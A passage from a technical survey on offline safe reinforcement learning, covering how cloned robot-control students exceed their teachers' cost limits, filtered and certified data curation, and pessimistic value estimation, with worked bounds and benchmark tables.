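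A margin can also reduce reward, probably more on DSRL's speed-limit tasks than on its goal tasks, where the trade-off between reward and cost is weaker.

Even a sufficient margin keeps only the student's average cost within the limit. At one error in 50,000 steps, about 2% of the student's episodes still contain an error, and each of those episodes has a cost of about 500, or 20 times the limit.

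### Why the teacher rarely shows how to recover

The table's last two columns differ by a factor of about 25 or less, depending on the error rate, and the whole difference comes from the student's ability to get out of trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that includes recovery:

$$J_C(\pi_S) \le J_C(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

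Costs here are undiscounted, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always leave a hazard within 20 steps and then carry on as usual, $u$ is about 20. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the extra cost is at most 2, as in the table.

However, $\epsilon$ in this bound is the student's error rate in the states the student visits, and cloning reduces errors only in the states the teacher visits. In the example without recovery, the student errs on 0.01% of steps in the teacher's states. If every step after the first error also counts as an error, the student errs on about 4.8% of steps in its own states. The bound is then useless, even though the teacher could have recovered every time.

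A teacher trained with CPO may well be able to leave a hazard, since its early policies probably drove into many. But recordings of the finished teacher show this only if it still enters hazards. A teacher with an average cost of 25 provides some examples of leaving them, and one with a cost of zero provides none. A stricter limit for the teacher creates a margin but also removes examples of recovery. A student that could query the teacher in unfamiliar states would not have this problem, but a fixed dataset does not allow such queries.

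### Does the extra cost have to grow with the square of the episode length?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's errors compound, because its actions affect the states it sees next. They derived a bound that grows with the square of the episode length. Ross and colleagues restate it for any cost between 0 and 1 per step:

$$J_C(\pi_S) \le J_C(\pi_T) + T^2\epsilon$$

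This time, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the teacher visits. In the example, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, about twice the actual figure of 48. In some cases the extra cost does grow as fast as the bound allows, so no better bound is possible from the error rate alone. The bound is on cost, so it applies directly to safety.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more favourable conclusion by fixing the number of recorded episodes and working out how the student's performance depends on episode length. A longer episode gives the student more time to go wrong, but it also provides more steps to learn from. If the student uses the same network at every step, its error rate per step can fall as episodes get longer, which cancels one of the two factors of $T$.

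The proof relies on the student and teacher visiting the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. The student's extra cost is at most this chance multiplied by the highest possible cost of an episode. In the example, this bound is $0.095 \times 1{,}000 = 95$.

Their main bound concerns reward, but it carries over to cost. If the reward for each step is defined as 1 minus the cost, any reward the student loses is exactly the cost it adds. For a student that chooses among $N$ candidate policies after seeing $n$ episodes, the bound becomes

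$$J_C(\pi_S) - J_C(\pi_T) \le \frac{8R\,\log(40N)}{n}$$

with 95% probability, where $R$ is the highest possible cost of an episode. For an episode in which every step can cost 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the extra cost grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

The guarantee still needs a lot of data. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 steps per episode, lowering the bound to 10 takes about 8,500 episodes. A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies, though a student may do much better in practice than this worst case.

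The result depends on several assumptions:

- The student learns by maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions, as in the cloning formula given earlier. Some other common measures of error lose the advantage.
- The student's network can represent the teacher exactly. If even the best available copy makes errors at some fixed rate, the quadratic growth can return.
- The student shares its parameters across time steps. A separate policy for each step would have much less data to learn from.
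- The teacher is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.

The last assumption matters for CPO because it trains policies that choose actions at random. Foster and colleagues prove that with a random teacher, the number of episodes needed to keep the extra cost below a fixed level can grow with the square of the episode length. The difficulty depends on how much the teacher's random choices affect future cost. If they hardly affect it, cloning is nearly as easy as with a deterministic teacher, but near the edge of a hazard, a little noise can determine whether the robot enters it.

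Switching off the teacher's randomness before recording would satisfy the assumption, though its cost would then need measuring again.

Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with PPO, switched off its randomness and cloned it into a network of the same design. They scaled rewards so that the teacher's total stayed about the same for every episode length. As the theory predicts, the student's shortfall in reward did not grow noticeably with length. The shortfall did grow in another experiment, where the task was to close brackets in the right order, and they attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. These experiments measured reward, so they do not show whether a safety cost would behave the same way.

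Another inequality in their paper can say something about over-limit episodes as well as the average. Applied to the probability of such an episode, it gives

$$P_S\left(C(\tau) > d\right) \le 2\,P_T\left(C(\tau) > d\right) + D_H^2$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities when the student or the teacher is in control. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ measures how much the student's episodes differ from the teacher's as a whole, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, it is about 0.098. The teacher has no over-limit episodes, so the bound for the student is 9.8%, close to the true figure of 9.3%. If 5% of the teacher's episodes were over the limit, the bound would be almost 20%.

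### Continuous actions

The bounds above count each action as either right or wrong. The Point robot's motors take continuous values, so a student will almost never reproduce the teacher's command exactly, though it will usually be close. If any difference counts as an error, the error rate is close to 100% and the bounds are useless.

A student's error can grow much faster than quadratically with the length of the episode. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control tasks in which the error grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, an error can grow about 130-fold in 100 steps and about 17,000-fold in 200.

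Every learning method that produces a student about as simple as the teacher gives that student a substantial chance of a high cost on at least one of these tasks, even though the tasks look easy. The system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance fade quickly with or without the teacher's control. The teacher is smooth and deterministic, and it never incurs any cost.

A simplified example from the same paper shows the cause. Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance from the teacher's path, which changes according to

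$$x_{t+1} = \xi \rho\, x_t + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the student's action, $\rho$ is a known number above 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The teacher stays on the path, where $x_t = 0$, so $\xi$ cannot be learned from its recordings. If the student responds to a deviation with $u_t = kx_t$, the deviation is multiplied at each step by $\rho + k$ when $\xi = 1$ and by $k - \rho$ when $\xi = -1$. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of $\rho$ or more. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of one millimetre can grow to 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

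This simplified system is unstable when left alone. In the full construction, a student that did nothing would keep the system under control, but it would not match the teacher's recorded actions. A smooth student that matches them has to respond to small deviations in a way that destabilises one of the possible systems.

The result applies to every method that learns only from the teacher's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with recorded costs. Cost labels don't help because the teacher's cost is always zero, whichever system it controls.

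Simchowitz and colleagues also trained students on one of these tasks. As training went on, the cloned student predicted the teacher's actions in held-out recordings more accurately but performed worse when it took control. It did worse than a controller that issued random commands. A tester who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the wrong version. More complex students, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did better.

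These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such explosion. Simchowitz and colleagues rule it out when the teacher keeps the system stable and its recorded states are spread out enough. Ordinary cloning then works, and the extra cost grows only about linearly with episode length. Random noise in the teacher's actions can provide this spread. Whether to record a CPO teacher with noise is therefore a trade-off, because noise can show the student how to correct small deviations, but Foster and colleagues' strongest guarantee requires a teacher without noise.

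The reassuring result also applies less well to a safety cost than to a reward, because it assumes that the cost changes gradually with the state and action. In Safety Gym, the reward for getting closer to a goal changes gradually, but the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. Suppose the teacher drives along the edge for 40 steps, half a centimetre outside it. A student that follows the same path one centimetre further in incurs a cost of 40 and earns almost the same reward. Maximising reward up to a cost limit encourages a teacher to take shortcuts this close to hazards.

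### What cloned students have cost in practice

Shao and colleagues used their recordings, ten episodes for each of 12 tasks, to test how well standard imitation methods preserve a teacher's cost. They set the limit at the teacher's average cost, so any student with a higher average cost than the teacher exceeded it.

They compared three methods that ignore cost. The first, behaviour cloning, trained on 70% of the recorded steps and used the rest for validation. The second, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains another network to distinguish the student's behaviour from the teacher's, and rewards the student when that network classifies its behaviour as the teacher's. GAIL has to run the student in the simulator during training. The third, IQ-Learn, learns a single function that represents both the teacher's apparent reward and a policy for pursuing it.

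The table shows how far each student's average cost exceeded its teacher's on eight of the tasks. A zero means the student's average cost was no higher than the teacher's. The brackets give the student's reward as a share of the teacher's.

| Task | Teacher's cost | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 51.1 | 0 (81%) | 7.3 (95%) | 20.3 (3%) |
| Point robot, buttons | 93.5 | 5.2 (70%) | 15.4 (73%) | 19.7 (7%) |
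| Car, goals | 45.2 | 0 (54%) | 20.6 (74%) | 0 (0%) |
| Doggo, goals | 57.9 | 1.7 (28%) | 15.0 (45%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hopper, large actions | 433.6 | 0 (16%) | 8.6 (99%) | 0 (7%) |
| Ant, large actions and contact forces | 653.2 | 213.9 (87%) | 242.3 (96%) | 0 (15%) |
| Swimmer, speed | 63.8 | 93.1 (58%) | 8.6 (95%) | 0 (36%) |
| Walker, speed | 130.1 | 14.0 (99%) | 10.2 (99%) | 0 (19%) |

Across all 12 tasks, cloning exceeded the teacher's cost in seven. The excess was small in the Safety Gym tasks but large for some of the other robots. The cloned swimmer cost about two and a half times as much as its teacher while earning little more than half the reward, so it was worse in both respects. (The largest reported excess, 393 for HalfCheetah, is hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues list a teacher's cost of 547.5 for that task, but their combined scores for reward and cost imply a figure below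 100.)

A low cost did not always mean that the student had copied the teacher's caution. The cloned hopper stayed within its limit but earned only 16% of the reward, perhaps because it fell early, ending the episode before it could incur much cost. IQ-Learn exceeded the teacher's cost in only three tasks, but it never earned more than 36% of the reward.

In every task, GAIL earned more reward than cloning but exceeded the teacher's cost. Resembling the teacher more closely overall was therefore not enough to match its cost, since a student can copy most of the teacher's behaviour and still get the few decisions near a hazard wrong.

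Shao and colleagues then added a cost constraint to GAIL, using a multiplier that rises whenever the student's cost exceeds the teacher's. A version that also tunes this multiplier on held-out data kept the excess below 3 in 11 of the 12 tasks, and the excess in the other was 13.3. The excess is therefore avoidable, at least for a student that, unlike an offline one, can observe its own costs in a simulator while it learns.

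These experiments do not show how much of the excess came from compounding errors. Shao and colleagues did not report how often the students chose wrong actions, and with only ten episodes, a student may have copied the teacher badly from the start.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on a physical robot with a human teacher. An operator used a joystick to drive a wheeled robot past two obstacles to a goal, and recorded ten slow, careful runs. A student cloned from these runs alone reached the goal without a collision in eight of ten trials. Although it had seen only careful driving, it spent an average of 3.8% of its time steps too close to an obstacle, more than the 2.5% that a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps would allow. Its successful trials took 36 seconds on average, compared with about 16 or 17 for students that also learned from faster runs. These figures are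 rough because there were only ten demonstrations and ten trials.

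## Does removing the unsafe episodes make the copy safe?

When a dataset includes the cost of every episode, there is an obvious way to improve on plain cloning: drop the over-limit episodes and clone the rest. For a cost limit $d$, the student trains only on

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}} = \{\tau \in \mathcal{D} : C(\tau) \le d\}$$

This is *filtered cloning*. It suits mixtures such as DSRL, where plain cloning would copy the reckless teachers along with the careful ones.

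### Scores on DSRL

Liu and colleagues compared plain and filtered cloning on all 38 DSRL tasks, which come from three simulators. The table shows the averages for each group of tasks. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest total recorded for a task and 1 is the highest.

| Tasks | Normalised cost, all episodes | Normalised cost, safe episodes only | Reward, all episodes | Reward, safe episodes only |
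|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and speed limits (Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks) | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Running and circling (Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks) | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Driving in traffic (MetaDrive, 9 tasks) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Plain cloning stayed within the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks, and filtered cloning did so on 31. Filtered cloning's average cost was also within the limit in all three groups. Liu and colleagues tested five other, more elaborate offline methods, and none of them achieved this.

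Removing the unsafe episodes reduced reward by very different amounts across tasks. On the driving tasks, the student's reward score fell by more than half. For the ant under a speed limit, the reward score was 0.98 with or without the filter, while the normalised cost fell from 3.72 to 0.29.

Seven tasks remained over the limit. In five of them the normalised cost was between 1.07 and 1.46, but it was 3.38 on the car's harder circle task (CarCircle2) and 3.25 on one of the driving tasks. Filtering more than halved the excess over the limit on the circle task, where plain cloning scored 6.44. On the driving task it raised the cost from 1.80 to 3.25 and lowered the reward from 0.42 to 0.17.

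A student can score below 1 and still break a limit, because each score is an average over three limits. The limits for the Safety Gymnasium tasks were 20, 40 and 80, so a student with a cost of 25 in all three tests would score 0.73 despite exceeding the strictest limit.

### Episodes that were safe by luck

A filter judges each episode by what happened in it. If chance played a part, a dangerous decision can leave a spotless record.

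Suppose a teacher can reach its goal by a detour, which always has a cost of 0, or by a shortcut. The shortcut has a cost of 250 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, and the robot cannot tell beforehand which it will be. The teacher takes the shortcut half the time, so its mean cost is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 250 = 12.5$, which is above the cost limit of 10.

The filter removes the 5% of episodes in which the shortcut went badly. Among the episodes that remain, the share containing the shortcut is

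$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

These episodes all have a cost of zero. But a student that copies them perfectly takes the shortcut 47% of the time, and one shortcut in ten still costs 250. Its mean cost is about 11.8, so filtering has hardly helped and the student breaks the limit.

The filter has less effect when harm is rarer. In every row of the next table, the teacher takes the shortcut half the time and has a mean cost of 12.5.

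| Chance that the shortcut goes badly | Cost when it does | Shortcuts left after filtering | Student's mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 33% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 250 | 47% | 11.8 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 49% | 12.3 |

More data from the same teacher would not change these figures, but recording the student's episodes and filtering out the unsafe ones again would cut the odds of a shortcut by a further tenth each round. Four rounds would bring the mean cost to just under 10, but they would require running the student, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

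Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe the same problem for rewards. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the recorded episodes that earned exactly 1, a third contain the gamble. A student cloned from these episodes therefore averages $-2.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.17$, however many episodes it trains on.

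They prove that selecting episodes by outcome is reliable only if the selection leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The shortcut example fails this condition because the shortcut never goes wrong in the filtered data. They propose grouping episodes by what the agent did and judging each group by its average outcome. In the example, the detour would have an average cost of 0 and the shortcut an average of 25, so a filter with a limit of 10 would remove every shortcut. Their algorithm learns the groups from the data, and it earned the full reward of 1 on the gambling task.

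Luck does not always mislead a student in this way. In Liu and colleagues' goal tasks, some starts are "lucky" because no hazard lies in the robot's way, and its sensors can detect this. A student can therefore learn to drive straight ahead when the way is clear and to steer around hazards otherwise. Filtering out unsafe episodes fails when chance affects the outcome after the decision, or when the sensors miss what separated the safe episodes from the unsafe ones.

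### Choosing episodes without a cost function

Filtered cloning also requires the cost of every episode. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) considers a case where nobody can write a trustworthy cost function. It assumes that someone can still say which of two short clips looks safer, and can occasionally judge whether a whole episode went over the cost limit. The method uses the comparisons to choose episodes and the judgements to check the choice.

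For each task, the method starts with 1,000 pairs of clips, each 30 steps long, and a label for the safer clip in each pair. A neural network learns a safety value $V(s)$ for every state such that the safer clip tends to have the higher total:

$$P(\text{clip 1 is safer}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_{t} V(s_t^{1}) + \sum_{t} V(s_t^{2})\right)}$$

The comparisons constrain only these totals, so the value of any one state is unreliable. The method therefore scores a whole episode by averaging $V$ over all its states, which cancels much of the noise. On nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming examined closely, the value fell as a violation approached, so the network gives low values to states near danger as well as to dangerous ones. These low values might help catch some lucky episodes, since a shortcut passes through the same states whether it goes well or badly, but Haroon and Fleming did not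 test this.

To decide how many of the top-scoring episodes to keep, the method draws 200 episodes at random from the dataset and uses a yes-or-no label for whether each went over the limit. It then tests the top 15% of episodes by score, then the top 20%, and so on up to 70%. For each selection, the hypothesis to reject is that more than 25% of its episodes are over the limit.

Suppose the dataset has 2,000 episodes, so that the top 15% contains 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled episodes are among them. If 76 of the 300 were over the limit, just above 25%, the chance of finding at most $k$ of them among the 30 would be

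$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{76}{i}\binom{224}{30-i}}{\binom{300}{30}}$$

This is about 8% with $k = 4$ and about 18% with $k = 5$. The method requires at most 10%, so the selection passes if no more than four of the 30 labelled episodes are over the limit. Certifying that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over the limit therefore requires a share of about 13% or less among the labelled ones.

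If a selection passes, the method tests the next larger one. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. A student then clones the certified episodes, or only the half with the highest reward.

### What the certificate covers and when the method refuses

The certificate states that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over the limit. It covers the training data and does not bound the student's cost. It is also based on recorded outcomes, so the filtered data in the shortcut example would qualify for a certificate even though the student breaks its limit.

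The method issues a false certificate for at most 10% of random draws of the 200 episodes. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each of 14 tasks and several sample sizes, the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%.

That differs from the probability that a given certificate is false. On the Point robot's harder goal task, the method issued a certificate in only 5% of draws, and every one was wrong because even the top 15% of episodes was too unsafe. On the easier goal task, it issued one in 65% of draws, and only 7% of those were wrong. A certificate therefore means little on a task where the method rarely issues one. Haroon and Fleming suggest using the same 200 labels to estimate how often the method would issue a certificate, and reporting that rate with the certificate.

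If the first selection fails the test, the method certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The size of this selection comes from a lower estimate of the share of safe episodes in the dataset. Extra labels help if the true unsafe share of the top 15% is slightly below 25%, but not if it is above 25%. On the easier goal task, using 360 labels instead of 200 would raise the certification rate to 90%.

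### How safe the students were

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks, with a limit of 20 for the speed-limit tasks and 25 for navigation. The students stayed within the limit on 12 tasks. Filtered cloning that used the true cost of every episode did so on the same 12.

The method issued certificates on only four tasks, and all four students were within the limit. The other eight successes came from uncertified selections. One reason these selections weren't certified is that the test is stricter than the student's safety requires. With a limit of 25, the test counts an episode with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe, but the student only has to keep its average cost below 25.

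As with ordinary filtering, the students earned less reward. On the Point robot's easier goal task, the reward was 17.5 when cloning every episode, 10.4 when cloning only the truly safe ones and 7.2 when cloning only the certified ones. On five further tasks, all the students met a limit of 10, but a drone earned a reward of 42, compared with 383 for a clone of the whole dataset. The method cannot detect when a student has become safe by doing very little.

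The comparisons helped less than one might expect. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone chose episodes well enough to keep students within the limit on 11 of the 15 tasks. But labels used for training cannot also serve as an independent check, and training on comparisons instead leaves all 200 free for that purpose.

In these experiments, the simulator's cost function supplied every comparison and label. Haroon and Fleming simulated mistakes by reversing up to 30% of the comparisons, which made the selections worse but did not raise the rate of false certificates above 10%. They did not reverse any of the 200 labels that the guarantee depends on, and people judging real episodes would presumably get some of those labels wrong.

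### Clean data and unsafe students

The three failures involve two different problems. On the Point robot's harder button and circle tasks, even policies cloned from only the truly safe episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25, with costs of 32.9 and 44.2, and the method correctly withheld certification.

The result for the Swimmer, a swimming robot under a speed limit, is more troubling. Only 14.5% of its selected episodes were over the limit, well under the 25% that a certificate allows, although the method could not certify them. The student's average cost was still 58.9 against a limit of 20, with large differences between training runs. A student trained on a larger selection, chosen with the same scores, had a cost of about 15, so the cautious selection had apparently left out data that the student needed.

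Removing every over-limit episode did not solve the problem either. Clones trained only on safe episodes still exceeded the limit on three of the 20 tasks: the two above and the Swimmer, where the clone's cost was 36.8.

Haroon and Fleming give two reasons why a student trained only on safe episodes may still be unsafe. Any student makes cloning errors, and the data may leave little margin for them, because a filter with a limit of 25 accepts an episode with a cost of 24. Scoring episodes by comparison favours those far below the limit. Haroon and Fleming also ran a version of their method that uses the scores but skips the test. On the 11 tasks where this version and filtered cloning both stayed within the limit, the average normalised cost was 0.46 for this version and 0.53 for filtered cloning, which used the true safe episodes.

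Low-cost data can produce a high-cost student. As a control, Haroon and Fleming cloned only the lowest-reward episodes of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. Those episodes had a mean cost of about 40, compared with 115 for the whole dataset, but the student's cost was 109. They attribute the student's high cost to the episodes being too incoherent to copy.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) makes the same point about data that contain no unsafe states, since a policy cloned from such data can still reach states outside the data. The method therefore uses the cloned policy only to restrict a further round of learning and does not rely on it as a safe controller.

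### Whole episodes or single steps

Dropping a whole episode because of a few bad steps seems wasteful. An alternative is to keep all the data but give safer steps more weight:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $A(s,a)$ measures how much the step improved the safety value, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more extreme. Haroon and Fleming found that weighting steps this way usually fails, even when the weights come from the simulator's exact costs instead of a learned value. With exact costs for each step, the students' average costs were 235 for HalfCheetah and 169 for the ant, against a limit of 20.

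They explain why with the example of a robot moving along a corridor. At each step, the robot can act safely, at no cost, or take a risk, at a cost of 1. The state records only how far along the corridor the robot is. In 20% of the recorded episodes, an expert always acts safely. In the rest, the robot has an independent 70% chance of acting safely at each step.

At each point in the corridor, 76% of the recorded actions are safe ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7$). A plain clone learns this proportion and almost never completes a long corridor without cost. If safe steps count 20 times as much as risky ones in training, the student acts safely 98.4% of the time. It completes about one in five 100-step episodes without cost, but only about one in six million 1,000-step episodes. If we keep only whole episodes without cost, essentially all of them are the expert's, and a student that clones those is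 always safe.

The corridor is an extreme case, because the state contains no information about earlier actions. In real tasks the state partly reflects them, so reweighting can sometimes work. On the Point robot's easier goal task, sufficiently extreme weights reduced the cost to 16.4. Selecting whole episodes reduced it further, to 8.8, but also gave a lower reward, 7.5 instead of 10.8. On the harder goal tasks for the Point robot and the car, no setting of the weights brought the cost within the limit.

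Short clips are an intermediate option. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) train students on both safe and unsafe clips, labelled by a person, together with comparisons of how well the robot performed. Haroon and Fleming tested the simpler approach of cloning only the truly safe clips, and the student met the limit on 2 of 15 tasks.

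A likely reason is that the steps leading up to a violation often don't count as unsafe themselves. If a robot drives straight at a hazard, a filter on steps or clips removes the part inside the hazard and keeps the approach. The student then learns to drive towards hazards but has no examples of what to do when it reaches one. A filter on whole episodes removes the approach too.

Seo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a filter that accepted or rejected individual steps according to how closely they resembled ten safe demonstrations. The resulting student stayed within the limit on 7 of 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks. On their physical robot, it spent 6.4% of its time too close to an obstacle, compared with 3.8% for the student cloned from careful runs alone. The filter estimated which steps were safe, so wrong estimates may have caused some of these failures.

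### Other students trained on the certified episodes

A certificate describes the data, so any offline method can train on the selected episodes. Haroon and Fleming tried this with the constrained decision transformer (CDT), a student that predicts the action that would lead to a target reward and a target cost. When trained on the full datasets, CDT exceeded the cost limit on all eight goal and button tasks, whatever target they set. When they lowered the target cost from 25 to 5 on the car's easier goal task, the actual cost rose from 37.8 to 40.9.

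They then retrained the student on the four tasks that had certified selections, with three selections per task and three training runs per selection. All 36 students were within the limit. On the two tasks where students had previously been unsafe, both the safety improvement and the loss of reward were large.

| Task | Cost, full data | Cost, certified data | Reward, full data | Reward, certified data |
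|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 36.8 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| Car, goals | 36.9 | 6.8 | 26.1 | 7.5 |

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy directly from comparisons between clips, was within the limit in 28 of 36 runs. All eight failures were on the two-legged walker, where the certified selections made up about a fifth of the dataset. That was probably too little data for this method.

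The permitted share of unsafe episodes affects some students more than others. When Haroon and Fleming allowed 40% instead of 25%, eight tasks received certificates, and the pair tested three selections on each. Plain cloning met the limit on 22 of the 24 selections, CPL on 17 and CDT on 14. A clone imitates the bulk of the data, so a minority of unsafe episodes has limited influence. CDT favours the behaviour that earned the most reward, which is often in the unsafe minority.

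Clean data also cannot correct a fault in the learning method. On a task where a small car runs at speed, cloning the whole dataset gave a cost below 1, but CDT exceeded the cost limit of 10. Retraining CDT on a certified selection in which only 5% of episodes were over the limit still left one run in three slightly above it, at 11.1.

### Testing the student itself

Since the certificate does not cover the student, Haroon and Fleming also ran each finished student for 100 episodes and counted how many went over the limit. Pooling all 15 tasks, they could say with 90% confidence that at most 22.4% of episodes did so. The same upper bound was 24.3% for clones trained on the truly safe episodes and 62.7% for clones trained on all episodes. Even students trained only on episodes within the limit therefore exceed it fairly often, although their average cost usually complies.

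To bound the average cost, they ran every student for another 2,000 episodes. On 10 of the 15 tasks, each of the five students had an average cost within the limit, with 90% confidence for each student separately. Such a test provides far more information about a particular student than a certificate for its data does, but it requires running a student that may be unsafe.

On the Point robot's easier circle task, the same procedure produced five students. Three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1, above the limit of 25. Neither the size of a student's training selection nor the share of unsafe episodes in it predicted cost well enough to identify which students would exceed the limit before they ran.

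## Can a student earn more than its teacher without becoming unsafe?

Filtered cloning discards every over-limit episode, including the parts that were fast and harmless. Offline reinforcement learning is designed to keep those parts. It uses the recordings to estimate how much reward and cost follow each action, then builds a policy from the best pieces of different episodes.

### Recombining recorded behaviour

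Suppose a careful teacher and a fast teacher drive the same course with a cost limit of 25. Both pass through the same point at the same speed halfway along the course.

| Policy | First half | Second half | Whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful teacher | reward 8, cost 5 | reward 8, cost 5 | reward 16, cost 10 |
| Fast teacher | reward 15, cost 60 | reward 15, cost 5 | reward 30, cost 65 |
| Recombined student | reward 8, cost 5 | reward 15, cost 5 | reward 23, cost 10 |

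A filter keeps only the careful teacher's episodes, so a student cloned from the filtered data earns 16. A student that copies the careful teacher up to the halfway point and the fast teacher afterwards earns 23 at the same cost. No recorded episode combines the teachers in this way, but each action the student takes was taken by one of them.

Many offline methods find such combinations by repeatedly updating two value estimates:

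$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the student would take there. At the last step before the halfway point, the careful teacher's data supply $r$ and $c$, while the fast teacher's data supply the best value for what comes next. Further updates carry this information back to the start of the course.

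A problem arises when $a'$ is an action that neither teacher took in $s'$, because the network still returns an estimate that no recorded data supports.

### Two environments with the same recordings

No algorithm can overcome this limit using recordings alone. Suppose every teacher takes a detour that has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20. An untried shortcut has a reward of 20. Environments A and B are identical except that the shortcut has a cost of 0 in A and 250 in B.

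The recordings cannot reveal which environment they came from, because they never include the shortcut. Any learning algorithm therefore produces the same student in both. If that student takes the shortcut with probability $q$, its expected cost in environment B is

$$20(1-q) + 250q = 20 + 230q$$

With a cost limit of 25, $q$ can be at most about 2.2%. But in environment A, the same student misses almost all of the extra reward it could have earned safely, and more recordings of the detour would not help. If the detour already had a cost of 25, the student could not use the shortcut at all.

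Extra information, such as a map of the hazards or a reason to believe that similar actions have similar costs, can show whether an untried action is safe. A neural network's estimate of an untried action's cost relies on similar actions having similar costs. This assumption often holds in open space but often fails at the edge of a hazard.

### Coverage and pessimism

Formal guarantees for offline learning express this limit through *coverage*, which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a policy would visit. A common measure is the largest ratio between the time a policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the dataset:

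$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\rho^\pi(s,a)}{\rho^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}$$

If the careful and fast teachers supply equal amounts of data, the recombined student has a ratio of about 2. If the fast teacher supplies 1% of the data, the ratio is about 100. The ratio is infinite for the untried shortcut.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the role of such ratios in the theory. The amount of data needed grows with the ratio and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. When the ratio is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an improvement without further assumptions. Steier recommends measuring coverage before using a student, and not using the student if coverage is poor.

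*Pessimism* means judging each policy by the worst value consistent with the data. The offline bounds that Steier highlights concern reward, but a short argument extends the idea to a cost limit. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ and $\hat J_C(\pi)$ be estimates of a policy's reward and cost, with errors of at most $u(\pi)$ and $u_C(\pi)$. A pessimistic student solves

$$\max_\pi\; \hat J(\pi) - u(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_C(\pi) + u_C(\pi) \le d$$

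If the error bounds are correct, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is within the limit. It also satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2u(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } J_C(\pi) + 2u_C(\pi) \le d$$

So the student does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well and whose cost is far enough below the limit. With a limit of 25 and a cost error of up to 5, the guarantee covers policies with a cost of 15 or less. In the shortcut example, the data are consistent with any cost from 0 to 250, so a pessimistic student assumes 250 and takes the detour.

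In practice, nobody knows how to compute reliable error bounds for a large neural network. The methods below use cruder substitutes, which cause most of their failures.

### Why errors in the cost estimate matter more

A student that overestimates a route's reward may choose a slower route but can still stay within the limit, whereas a student that underestimates a route's cost can break the limit.

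Searching for high reward makes such underestimates more likely to matter. Suppose 20 high-reward routes each cost 40, against a limit of 25, and the cost estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each route has only a 7% chance of being estimated as within the limit, but the chance that at least one is comes to about 75%, and a student searching for high reward will take it.

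Online training would measure the cost of 40 in the next batch of episodes and could then correct the policy. Offline training collects no new episodes, so it can't make that correction. Even a Lagrangian multiplier, which online training adjusts using measured cost, has to be adjusted using an estimate. If that estimate is too low, the multiplier falls and the student takes more risks.

### Penalties, reweighting and target costs

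*BCQ-Lagrangian* applies a Lagrangian penalty to batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method that generates actions similar to the recorded ones and chooses among them by estimated value. With the penalty, it favours actions with a high value of

$$Q(s,a) - \nu\, Q_C(s,a)$$

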